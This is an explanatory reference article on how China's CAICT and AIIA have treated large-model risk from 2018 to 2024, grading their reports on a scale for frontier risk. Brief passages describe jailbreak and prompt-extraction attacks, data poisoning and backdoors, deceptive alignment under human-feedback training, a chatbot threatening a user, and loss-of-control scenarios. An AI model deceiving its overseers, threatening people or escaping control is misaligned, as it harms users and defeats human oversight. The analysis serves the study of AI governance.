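# CAICT and AIIA reports and Chinese industry safety commitments on large-model risk

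## What CAICT and AIIA are, and what counts as frontier risk

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which has more than a thousand member companies, universities and institutes. The two bodies publish reports on AI risks, test Chinese models and organise voluntary company pledges. The best known of these pledges is the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which 17 companies initially signed. No company is legally required to follow any of these texts. They are of interest because of who writes and signs them, and how far they address the most serious risks: help with mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

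### The institute and the alliance

CAICT began in 1957 as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. According to a member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute in 1998 and took the name of the present ministry in 2008. In a profile for GSA, a mobile-industry association, CAICT describes itself as a think tank for the government and a development platform for industry.

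Much of CAICT's influence comes from its past in telecoms. DigiChina's *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018) describes an institute that certified equipment in the ministry's 5G trials, contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sent experts to the working groups of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. DigiChina also reads CAICT's white papers as part of the ministry's effort to assert a role in fields where several state bodies compete. That motive is relevant to CAICT's publications on AI risk, since the ministry has an interest in claiming authority over the subject.

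Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) estimates that CAICT has perhaps the largest public output on AI governance of any comparable Chinese think tank. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, is well placed to judge this but not detached, because it has collected company safety practices jointly with CAICT. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that leading Chinese institutions launched in February 2025.

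AIIA began as an instrument of industrial policy. *China calls for AI alliance* (Cheng, 2017) reported that it launched on 13 October 2017 with more than 240 companies and institutes, with CAICT among the leading bodies. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) traces its founding to a group led by four state bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its purpose was to carry out the 2017 national AI development plan. The alliance also helped distribute funding. The company that won its 2018 medical AI competition received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

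Of the 567 members that AIIA named in March 2020, 511 were companies. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, compared with 19 percent of the middle tier and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold conclude that AIIA's activities probably follow the central government's priorities where these differ from industry's. They infer this largely from the membership list and a few examples, so it is only a reasonable presumption.

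The alliance has since grown to 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards. AI safety is a small part of its work. The working groups that AIIA added in 2025 cover agriculture, smart ports and AI application providers, and the ministry official who addressed the February 2026 plenary called manufacturing the primary arena for AI. His other points included stronger industry self-regulation.

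CAICT, AIIA and the ministry's AI standards committee share personnel. Wei Kai directs CAICT's AI research institute (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #17*, 2024). In February 2026 he presented AIIA's annual report as head of its General Group. By April he was also speaking as secretary general of the ministry's committee (SESEC, *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*, 2026).

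CAICT and AIIA can fairly be called quasi-official. They cannot oblige a company to do anything or stop a model's release. But according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's perspective, and they also contribute to policy and legislation. A CAICT report is therefore decent evidence of what the ministry's advisers think, but much weaker evidence of what the ministry will do.

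### What kind of document binds whom

CAICT publishes its research under several labels, including white paper, blue book and research report. All of these are studies, and none is legally binding on companies.

An industry standard (also translated "sector standard") sets out how companies should build, describe or test something, and it goes through a committee. The ministry set up its first committee for AI standards, MIIT/TC1, in December 2024, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reported that its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and that its remit covered large language models and AI risk management. SESEC reports that by April 2026 the committee had issued 23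 industry standards and had 261 more under study or formally proposed. A separate body in the communications industry, CCSA TC602, does the early research, and AIIA links companies to the ministry.

CAICT can then test products against the resulting standard. According to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, CAICT's AI institute based a benchmark for embodied intelligence (robots and other AI with a physical body) on a forthcoming sector standard, and six companies completed the first round of testing. In this way, an idea in a CAICT report can influence what companies do without becoming law. Most Chinese standards are formally recommendations, but companies have reason to follow them if they want a good test score or a regulator's approval.

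A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies. AIIA organises the text and the signatures, and breaking the commitment is not in itself illegal. Binding rules come from state bodies with legal powers.

The central binding rule for generative AI is the Interim Measures of July 2023, which require developers to file public chatbots and image generators with the government before release. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the country's main online censor. According to Concordia AI, which draws on accounts by a Chinese consultancy and other analysts, the developer tests its model against a bank of questions, gives officials access before release, and needs approval at both provincial and national level. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. The tests mainly cover content. The national standard that supports filing, the Standardization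 Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31. The list does not mention loss of control or help with weapons or cyberattacks.

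The standard's drafters include Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but not CAICT. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says that CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. CAICT, the institute that writes most about AI risk, sits under a different part of the state from CAC, which controls model releases.

### Anquan, and why translations differ

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in this field tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and faults, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. Competent translators differ on which word to use.

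The filing standard's Chinese drafters, for example, gave it the English title "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "safety" instead, reasoning that the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. That is debatable, since the document's list of risks opens with incitement to subvert state power, but "security" would mislead English readers in other ways. Official usage also varies. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic policy roughly every five years, called for systems to oversee AI. Concordia AI pointed out that the official English version used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents used "security". Someone reading only the English could mistake a translator's choice for a change of policy.

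"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports Sheehan's argument, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), that the Party's stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mostly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. The older sense is still in use. At AIIA's February 2026 plenary, a former vice minister called for an "autonomous and controllable" technology architecture in a speech about manufacturing and industrial competitiveness.

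Analysts disagree about how much the vocabulary of AI safety hides differences between Chinese and Western views. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that the two diverge in fundamental ways, despite a growing belief among Western researchers that they are converging. A few months later, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new TC260 framework, alongside the Party's undiminished focus on information content. These findings are compatible because a single Chinese document can use *anquan* for both political censorship and bioweapons. The word's meaning depends on which harm the passage names.

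### The terms

"Large model" (大模型) is the common Chinese term for an AI model with very many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The language models behind chatbots are the usual example.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find and fix weaknesses. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* observes that researchers and policymakers use the term differently, and that its meaning varies with the kind of system. A company's promise to red-team commits it to little unless the company specifies which harms its testers will try to provoke.

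Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable general AI models, chiefly through help with mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks, or through loss of control. The term excludes bias, privacy leaks and illegal content, however serious. Chinese official texts contain this category in substance. According to Concordia AI's summary, TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable in future.

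The filing standard comes from the only line of documents that feeds directly into pre-release approval, and its language on frontier risk was dropped when a technical document became a national standard. The technical document, which TC260 issued in February 2024, encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and biological weapons, but set no test for them. The first draft of the national standard left that language out, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The final version lists 31 risks but does not restore it.

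Loss of control (失控) is the hardest term to define. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has been comparing vocabulary with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). *Part II* (2025), by the military-law scholar Li Qiang, covers only loss of control and states at the start that Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI.

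Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene. Because either condition is enough, this definition is very broad. It includes a translation program that garbles a contract, since the program has missed its intended goal, even though anyone can switch it off.

The glossary also puts different dangers under one heading. It quotes version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025, on a future AI that leaps in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. It then quotes the same framework on terrorists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. In the second passage, the knowledge is out of control, but the AI system is doing what its user asks. Most English-language writers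 would call this misuse.

"Loss of control" therefore has a narrower meaning below than in the glossary. It means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. Help with weapons counts as misuse, whatever word the Chinese text uses. Counting appearances of 失控 ("loss of control") would overstate Chinese attention to runaway AI.

### A yardstick in four steps

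Mentioning a risk takes almost no effort, and some mentions mean much more than others. This reference distinguishes between them using the following scale, which is its own and which neither CAICT nor AIIA uses.

1. **Reported.** The author passes on a worry as the view of others, for instance that some scientists fear AI could escape control.
2. **Listed.** The author names the risk, in the text's own name, as something AI may bring about.
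3. **Matched.** The author pairs the risk with a test or safeguard aimed at it. A general call for more testing is not enough.
4. **Tied to a threshold.** The author fixes in advance a level of capability or risk at which development or release stops.

The 2024 version of TC260's framework is on the second step of the scale. It listed frontier risks, but Concordia AI found that its technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at them. Version 2.0 reaches the third step for loss of control, because the passages that CISS reproduces include regular tests by developers of whether a model might pose that risk. The wording is firmer in the glossary's English, where developers are "required" to test, than in the Chinese, which says only that they test regularly. Company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which attaches conditional commitments to risk thresholds, are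 on the fourth step.

The scale grades only published text. A developer may run tests that it never publishes, or publish a threshold and then ignore it. A high grade also doesn't imply legal force. The filing standard has far more practical power over Chinese developers than any CAICT report, but its list of 31 risks doesn't reach even the first step of the scale on frontier risk.

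## From trustworthy AI to large-model governance, 2018 to 2023

CAICT first wrote about AI risk as a branch of cybersecurity. In 2021 it adopted the international language of "trustworthy AI", and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 it turned to the governance of large models. Its lists of risks changed with the technology, but severe misuse and loss of control hardly appeared in them before the end of 2023. The clearest mention, in a November 2023 report, is only a warning repeated from AI researchers.

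### Security before large models

CAICT published its AI security white paper (人工智能安全白皮书) in 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains the opening and closing parts in English, where CAICT gave AI security three tasks: to reduce the risks from immature technology and malicious use, to apply AI more widely in cybersecurity and public safety, and to build a management system for AI's steady development. CAICT therefore treated AI as both a source of risk and a tool of the state, and recommended uses including intrusion detection, control of financial fraud, faster censorship of online content and the monitoring of public opinion.

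The paper sorts risks into six classes. Four concern cyberspace: weaknesses in networks and software, biased or leaked data, faulty or opaque algorithms, and harmful information. The other two are societal risks, such as unemployment and physical injury, and national risks to military and political security. CAICT proposed laws, standards, monitoring technology, security assessments, training for specialists and a stronger domestic industry. It also wanted companies to discipline themselves and countries to avoid an AI arms race. Lastly, it recommended guiding public opinion to "reduce social anxiety" about accidents with new technology.

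The translated parts score nothing on the four-step scale for weapons or loss of control. Cyberattacks are a closer case, because CAICT listed "systemic cybersecurity risks caused by malicious applications of AI technologies". But its examples were systems for narrow tasks such as recognising speech or recommending content, and it described no particular attack. Runaway AI comes up only as background, when CAICT cites the 2017 Asilomar Principles as evidence that people had long wanted AI to be secure and ethical. Some of those principles concern superintelligent and self-improving AI.

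A year later, CAICT published a companion paper on data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书（2019 年）* (2019). It again recommends laws, ethical norms, standards, technical tools and training.

In December 2020, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (AI Security Framework), by Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues (2020), took a more practical approach and offered companies a plan for building up their defences. The team came from CAICT's security institute, Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau guided the work.

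Wei and colleagues examined what could go wrong at each of eight stages in an AI system's life, from first idea to disposal. Most of their technical material concerns attacks on machine learning. In an adversarial attack, someone makes small changes to an input so that the model misreads it. An attacker may also corrupt the training data, hide a backdoor in the model or steal the model. These attacks were researchers' main concerns at the time. The team counted 17,370 papers on adversarial attacks and defences, more than on any other topic in the field.

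The remedy is to build five capabilities in order, an approach adapted from a cybersecurity model. A company starts by designing its systems securely, then adds passive defences, a specialist team that monitors and responds, threat intelligence, and finally legal action against attackers. Wei and colleagues conceded that existing technology could support only the first two.

They also limited the framework to endogenous (内生) security, a term CAICT used again in its 2024 reports. The framework covered faults in AI infrastructure and design, and the failures in use that follow directly from them. They left misuse mainly to the law and to industry regulators. The framework therefore deliberately omits help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the omission is not evidence that the team thought them unimportant. The team did, however, mention loss of control (失控) by name.

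### The trustworthy AI principles

CAICT wrote its Trustworthy AI White Paper (可信人工智能白皮书) with JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the e-commerce company JD.com. CAICT released it during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2021, according to *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021). The white paper was meant to turn the many abstract principles that governments and companies had already published into working technology and business practice.

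The preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) names the qualities that AI should have:

- controllable and reliable;
- transparent and explainable;
- protective of privacy;
- clear about who is responsible;
- diverse and inclusive ("diversity and tolerance" in the translation that CSET published).

CAICT and JD Explore Academy singled out stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns behind this list. These match the main risks in He's account, which are unsafe algorithms, opaque models and decisions biased by data.

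The technical remedies in CSET's summary include federated learning, which lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can identify an individual. The summary also mentions more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to price, such as crashes and wrong decisions, and would be a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

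The advice on AGI is a change from 2018, when CAICT recommended international research cooperation partly to move AI from specialised towards general intelligence. But CSET's summary doesn't name any harm that caution would prevent, so there is too little information to place the advice on the scale. The five principles don't reach the first step either, because they describe the qualities of a good product and don't mention frontier risk.

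That omission was not unique to China. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) called the paper China's first high-profile one on the subject and found it similar to foreign efforts. CAICT and JD Explore Academy cited the G20's 2019 AI principles, which don't address those dangers either.

The 2021 framework remained in use. CAICT's general AI white paper of the following year, *人工智能白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), includes it as a figure.

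### What "controllable" meant

In the 2018 white paper, CAICT mostly used "controllable" in the older sense of sovereign control. It wanted "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms so that foreign suppliers could not cut Chinese companies off. A model built from Chinese components could meet this demand even if it behaved unpredictably.

The 2020 framework concerns system behaviour, and one of its six aims is that functions be "reliable and controllable" (可靠可控). Wei and colleagues explained that a system should always behave as expected under its specified operating conditions and always remain under the control of its human operators. The 2021 principle pairs the same two words. Its preface also quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 call for "security, reliability, and controllability", so the older political sense persisted.

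Wei and colleagues had more ordinary dangers in mind than the idea of human control at all times might suggest. Under the heading of AI applications that go out of control (失控), they described smart systems in farming, chemical plants and the nuclear industry that malfunction or come under attack and then pollute soil, sea or air. They also listed self-driving cars, drones and medical robots that injure people, and fake videos of political leaders that cause unrest. Some of these accidents could be very serious, but none involves loss of control in the sense of an AI system pursuing its own course while people try and fail to stop it.

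Wei and colleagues noted that a designer may give an algorithm the wrong objective, so that it damages its surroundings while carrying out its task. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, worry about the same fault in far more capable systems. The framework includes it as one example in a list of design errors.

The framework's safeguards address loss of control in the ordinary sense of a malfunction. Under it, companies should restrict access, isolate components from one another, build in backups and emergency cut-offs, and have a self-driving car hand control back to the driver in time when danger arises. The framework would reach the third step if the scale graded malfunctions, because it matches a named risk with measures aimed at it. The scale grades only loss of control in the narrow sense, which the framework does not address, so the framework is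 not on it.

"Loss of control" was still used in its everyday sense, as when a driver loses control of a car, after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, the CAICT slide deck *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023) illustrated public distrust of AI with a news statistic that "loss of control" caused more than 90 percent of Tesla accidents.

### What ChatGPT changed

Two reports from late 2023 deal specifically with large models. In November, CAICT's policy institute and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）* (2023), a "blue report" on governance subtitled "from rules to practice". It compares how governments were responding to large models and proposes tools for China. In December, CAICT and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, published *大模型可信赖研究报告（2023 年）* (2023), a more technical report for industry. It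 collects what companies were doing to make their models trustworthy, and Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu also contributed.

Hallucination, in which a model fluently states falsehoods, became a leading concern. The blue report puts it first among the technical defects of large models. It explains that a model produces answers from probabilities, so it may give an overconfident answer where the evidence is vague. SenseTime and CAICT distinguished between answers that conflict with the user's request, with the model's earlier output, and with facts. They considered conflicts with facts the hardest to study and the most disruptive for users, and gave the example of a model that invents a drug dose.

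Attacks through the prompt were also new. A jailbreak uses role play or an invented scenario to get past a model's filters. SenseTime and CAICT grouped it with two related attacks, one that makes the model produce an answer the attacker has chosen and another that extracts its hidden instructions. They called such attacks the top security risk for large models. The blue report describes a cruder method, in which adding an irregular string of characters to the end of a prompt defeats the filter.

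Leaks and copyright were older subjects, but the concerns had changed. Earlier texts had discussed the risk of companies collecting too much personal data. Both reports describe users disclosing secrets themselves, citing employees at Samsung's semiconductor division who put confidential material into ChatGPT. In 2020, Wei and colleagues had discussed intellectual property mainly as something AI companies needed to protect from theft. In 2023, the concern was that AI companies were infringing other people's rights, and the blue report cites Getty Images' lawsuit accusing Stability AI of taking millions of pictures without permission.

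In the blue report, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also raise concerns about students and workers losing the ability to think for themselves, AI companions displacing human relationships, office workers losing their jobs, and a widening gap between those who can use large models and those who cannot.

These additions respond to chatbot behavior observed in 2023, and nearly all come with a news story or a published incident. Working from reported incidents is a sound way to find present harms, but it will miss any danger that has not yet produced an incident.

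### Emergence, and a warning at second hand

The blue report goes beyond incidents in one place, where it lists "emergence" (涌现) as the second technical defect. Emergence means that large models show abilities that smaller ones lack and that nobody specifically trained them to have. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that because no one knows the size at which an ability will appear, the abilities of existing models are sudden, unpredictable and uncontrollable.

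This use of "uncontrollable" is new because it refers to what a model is able to do, whereas the 2020 framework dealt with whether a system performs as specified. The evidence is weak, though. The report's example of emergence is an episode in which a user provoked ChatGPT and it threatened to publish his personal details, which is alarming behaviour but not obviously a new ability.

The passage then reports that many AI researchers have warned that sufficiently powerful models, if poorly controlled, could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth, with catastrophic results. This meets the first step on the scale for loss of control. A generous grader might give the second, because the report's own heading above the passage describes the models' abilities as uncontrollable. But a developer who cannot predict a model's abilities may still be able to switch it off, and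 the report attributes the warning of catastrophe to researchers instead of making it as its own claim.

On misuse, the report notes that large models make it easier to find software vulnerabilities and that attackers have used ChatGPT to write code for automated attacks. SenseTime and CAICT mention FraudGPT, a chatbot for criminals, along with phishing messages and malicious programs that steal personal data. These are cybercrimes of ordinary scale, and neither report describes an attack large enough to count as frontier risk. Their risk chapters also don't mention help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

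### Remedies for large models

The blue report favours "agile governance", which the World Economic Forum proposed in 2018. Under this approach, regulators act early, talk constantly with companies, revise their rules as the technology changes and tolerate mistakes where the risk is low. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave three reasons why fixed rules set in advance were no longer adequate: AI's autonomous evolution is hard to control, models change too quickly, and their opacity makes it hard to assign blame.

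The first reason, that a system's development is hard to control, could equally support a stricter approach, such as deciding beforehand which abilities would be too dangerous to release. The report instead uses it to argue for flexibility. Thresholds fixed in advance, the fourth step on the scale, do not fit easily with that flexibility, though a regulator could combine the two by revising the thresholds regularly.

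Jeffrey Ding, a scholar who translates Chinese writing on AI, translated the last two chapters of CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023) into English. These chapters propose three main tools that should help with risks "such as uncontrollability and misuse". The first is filing before release, and by November 2023 the Cyberspace Administration had issued filing numbers for 100 generative algorithms. The second is assessment of the model by companies and outside bodies during development and operation. The third is the use of watermarks and detection software afterwards to help trace what the model has produced.

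None of these tools is aimed at a system that escapes control. A watermark identifies the origin of a text or picture, and the report states that worries about information content were a core starting point for China's security assessments. The report also found that most evaluations measured skills such as Chinese comprehension, often with exam questions. It described too many competing standards, developers who gamed the scores, and a model that came tenth on one leaderboard but ranked near the top of another. The loss-of-control warning therefore remains at the first step, with no accompanying test or safeguard.

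The SenseTime report has a more detailed set of remedies, arranged by the layer at which a risk arises:

| Layer | Main risks | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | Vulnerabilities, theft of models and data | Scanning, encryption, isolated computing environments |
| Data | Privacy breaches, poisoned or biased data | Checks on sources, cleaning, secure "sandboxes" |
| Model | Prompt attacks, instability, bias | Testing, further training, monitoring of users |
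| Generated content | Hallucination, harmful output, copyright | Red-teaming, filters with human review, watermarks |

For the risks it lists, this is an advance on the blue report, because nearly every row pairs a problem with a specific measure. The red-teaming covers health, privacy and property, ethics, discrimination, crime and politically sensitive topics. The appendix consists of case studies in which SenseTime, Ant, Alibaba and Baidu present their own safety products, so the report is also partly a catalogue. Companies writing about existing practice are likely to favour risks for which they already have something to offer.

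Its outlook also covers a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method developers were using to align their models. In this method, people rank a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. SenseTime and CAICT warned that this can lead to "deceptive" alignment, where the reward is earned through deception, and called for automated oversight that could improve on human feedback. Many English-language researchers see deceptive alignment as a route to loss of control, because a model might behave well only until it has the chance to do otherwise. SenseTime and CAICT did not make that connection. They raised the problem while discussing whether a model's output agrees with mainstream social values.

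### The Bletchley summit

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration said that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also discussed problems of controlling such models.

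SenseTime and CAICT mention the declaration a month later, in a survey of international policy. They say the signatories want AI to be human-centred, trustworthy and responsible, and will cooperate on its risks, but they omit the warning about catastrophe. They also omit part of the voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. They include watermarks, disclosure of what models can do and research on societal risks, but not the promise to test for biosecurity and cybersecurity dangers before release.

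The same survey cites the open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a pause on systems more advanced than GPT-4. SenseTime and CAICT described the letter as alerting users to large models' "potential dangers" but did not specify them. That is at most a weak version of the first step, partly because work on the report had begun in September, before the summit. The team still had time to add the declaration to its list of policies, but it did not add the dangers named in the declaration to its own list of risks.

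CAICT's *全球数字治理白皮书（2023 年）* (2023), a white paper on global digital governance also published that month, adopted more of the summit's vocabulary. In the preface, CAICT wrote that a leap in "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) had sounded a safety alarm. It described the technology as having both civilian and military uses and dangers that are hard to predict, and noted an early consensus among major powers on safety cooperation. The only risks it said these features magnify were bias, disinformation, privacy leaks and copyright infringement. Military use and unpredictability are reasons to expect graver harms, but the preface doesn't name any, so it doesn't take the second step.

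### AIIA's early work on safety

AIIA was also active in this period, though less so than CAICT. In August 2019 it published a self-discipline convention for the industry (人工智能行业自律公约), which Wei and colleagues described as a way for an industry body to promote ethical conduct by companies. The convention was a precedent, at least in form, for the AI Safety Commitments of 2024. In December 2023 the alliance added a safety governance committee and a risk management system for AI.

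According to the blue report, AIIA drafted an evaluation method for large models to explore specific requirements for controllability and trustworthiness, as China then had no separate national standard for assessing such models. SenseTime and CAICT described what appears to be the same project as a series of CAICT standards for development, deployment and use, and called its fourth part, on trustworthiness, the first Chinese standard of its kind for large models. CAICT was already running a public platform for safety assessments by then, and in April 2024 it began the AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA.

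## CAICT's 2024 reports and their list of AI risks

In December 2024, CAICT published two reports that named help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a danger of AI. The risk chapters of its 2023 reports had not mentioned this danger. CAICT was more cautious about loss of control, mostly repeating what an international declaration and foreign institutes had said. It also explained how a company should manage risk, up to cancelling a release, but did not name any capability that would require cancellation.

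CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) (AI Risk Governance Report), a 31-page plan for industry from its AI research institute, covers AI risks more fully than its *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (2024) (AI Development Report), which surveys the technology and its uses and has one chapter on safety. CAICT also produced an AI Governance Blue Book (人工智能治理蓝皮书) that year. A later CAICT report on safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), cites the Blue Book as groundwork for CAICT's overall governance requirements and the Risk Governance Report as groundwork for its advice to industry.

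CAICT addressed the Risk Governance Report to companies and put them at the centre of managing AI risk because it thought governments could not manage it alone. Laws take a long time to write, and developers had already moved on from language models to robots and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. National regulators also struggle to enforce rules on open-source models, because anyone can download them and flaws or misuse spread quickly across borders. Because many firms contribute to one AI product, no single firm understands all of it.

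### Endogenous and derivative risk

CAICT sorts safety problems by where they arise. Endogenous (内生) problems are faults in the AI system itself. Derivative (衍生) problems follow from its use, and CAICT divides them by who is harmed: individuals and organisations, the state and society, or all humanity. The 2020 security framework covered only endogenous problems.

| Kind | Level | Problems | CAICT's example |
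|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Data | Harmful or poisoned training data, careless labelling, leaks of sensitive information | X's November 2024 privacy policy, which lets third parties train AI on users' information |
| Endogenous | Algorithms and models | Decisions that even experts cannot explain, attacks through prompts or altered inputs, theft of the model | None |
| Endogenous | Software and infrastructure | Backdoors and other weaknesses in computing, networks, hardware and software | Vulnerabilities in LocalAI, Lunary and other open-source projects in October 2024 |
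| Derivative | Individuals and organisations | Lost privacy and trade secrets, copyright infringement, crime, false information, ethical harms | A deepfake fraud of HK$200 million in Hong Kong |
| Derivative | State and society | Disinformation that threatens public order and political security, upheaval in employment | An IMF estimate that AI will affect 40 percent of jobs in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries |
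| Derivative | All humanity | Energy use and carbon emissions, misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI's o1 model |

Most of these entries had appeared before. The 2020 framework included poisoned data and backdoors, and the 2023 reports included prompt attacks, leaks and copyright. The last level is new, particularly its mention of weapons.

The division helps a company assign work, since engineers can clean a dataset while lawyers and policy staff deal with fraud. But it is a poor guide to how serious a risk is. Carbon emissions and weapons are at the same level only because both could affect everyone, and the table does not show that they need different kinds of precautions.

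### Where frontier risk appears

On weapons, CAICT wrote that people could abuse AI's capabilities in nuclear, biochemical and other dual-use fields, which would threaten the security of all humanity. CAICT gave this warning in its own name, so it counts as "listed", the second step on the scale. But the warning is only one sentence, followed by an example.

The Development Report uses the same two-part division, though it calls the first part "own safety" (自身安全). Its wording is stronger, and it describes the risks to all humanity as "unsustainable" and "uncontrollable". Its example of an unsustainable risk is the energy OpenAI used to train GPT-3, about 1,287 megawatt-hours. It then warns that frontier models may in future cause uncontrollable, extreme risks in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields. "Uncontrollable" (不可控) refers here to the harm that might follow.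 CAICT does not describe an AI system escaping its operators, so this is also a listed misuse risk.

The Risk Governance Report mentions loss of control (失控) several times, with different meanings. It cites a Brookings report on developers who adapt another company's model and build it into their own software. Neither the developer nor the company then understands the whole system, which may lead to errors and loss of control. When the Risk Governance Report introduces its taxonomy, it describes loss of control and mistaken decisions as endogenous problems that cause "operational" risks. It adds that derivative problems such as privacy violations and discrimination may lead to greater harm as AI spreads. CAICT probably meant an ordinary malfunction here, as the 2020 framework did, because otherwise it would be treating a runaway system as a smaller worry than a privacy breach.

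CAICT uses the catastrophic sense only when it surveys others' views. It reports the Bletchley Declaration's warning that misuse of frontier models, or unintended loss of control over them, could bring serious or even catastrophic risks. It also reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute treats the autonomy of frontier models as a core risk category alongside misuse. This is only the first step on the scale, "reported", but it is an advance on December 2023, when CAICT and SenseTime cited the same declaration without mentioning catastrophic risks.

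CAICT's summary of a 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks is less complete. CAICT attributes the article to 25 experts and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The summary covers social injustice, automated warfare, crime and how one risk can set off another, but omits the article's warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

In the Development Report, CAICT uses 失控 ("out of control") in a much milder sense. It writes that individuals and organisations suffer when people abuse the technology or it gets out of control. Its example is criminals who used AI to swap faces and voices in frauds of up to a million yuan, where the AI did what the criminals wanted.

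Large cyberattacks get the least attention of the main frontier risks. CAICT quotes a security company's finding that phishing emails rose by 1,000 percent in 2023. In the Development Report, CAICT names cyberspace among the areas of national risk and describes an attack on AI systems, in which hackers exploited a flaw in Ray, an open-source AI framework, to hijack computing power worth more than a billion dollars. But neither report describes AI helping someone attack, say, a power grid.

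### The claim about OpenAI's o1

CAICT's only evidence for its weapons warning in the Risk Governance Report concerns o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. CAICT wrote that OpenAI had admitted in September 2024 that o1 "significantly" increased the risk of misuse. It also claimed, incorrectly, that the model carried the highest level of risk on questions involving CBRN weapons.

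On 12 September, OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for early versions of o1. In an updated card for the full model, dated 5 December, OpenAI (2024) rated o1's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk "medium" on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, and confirmed that the September versions had the same rating. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

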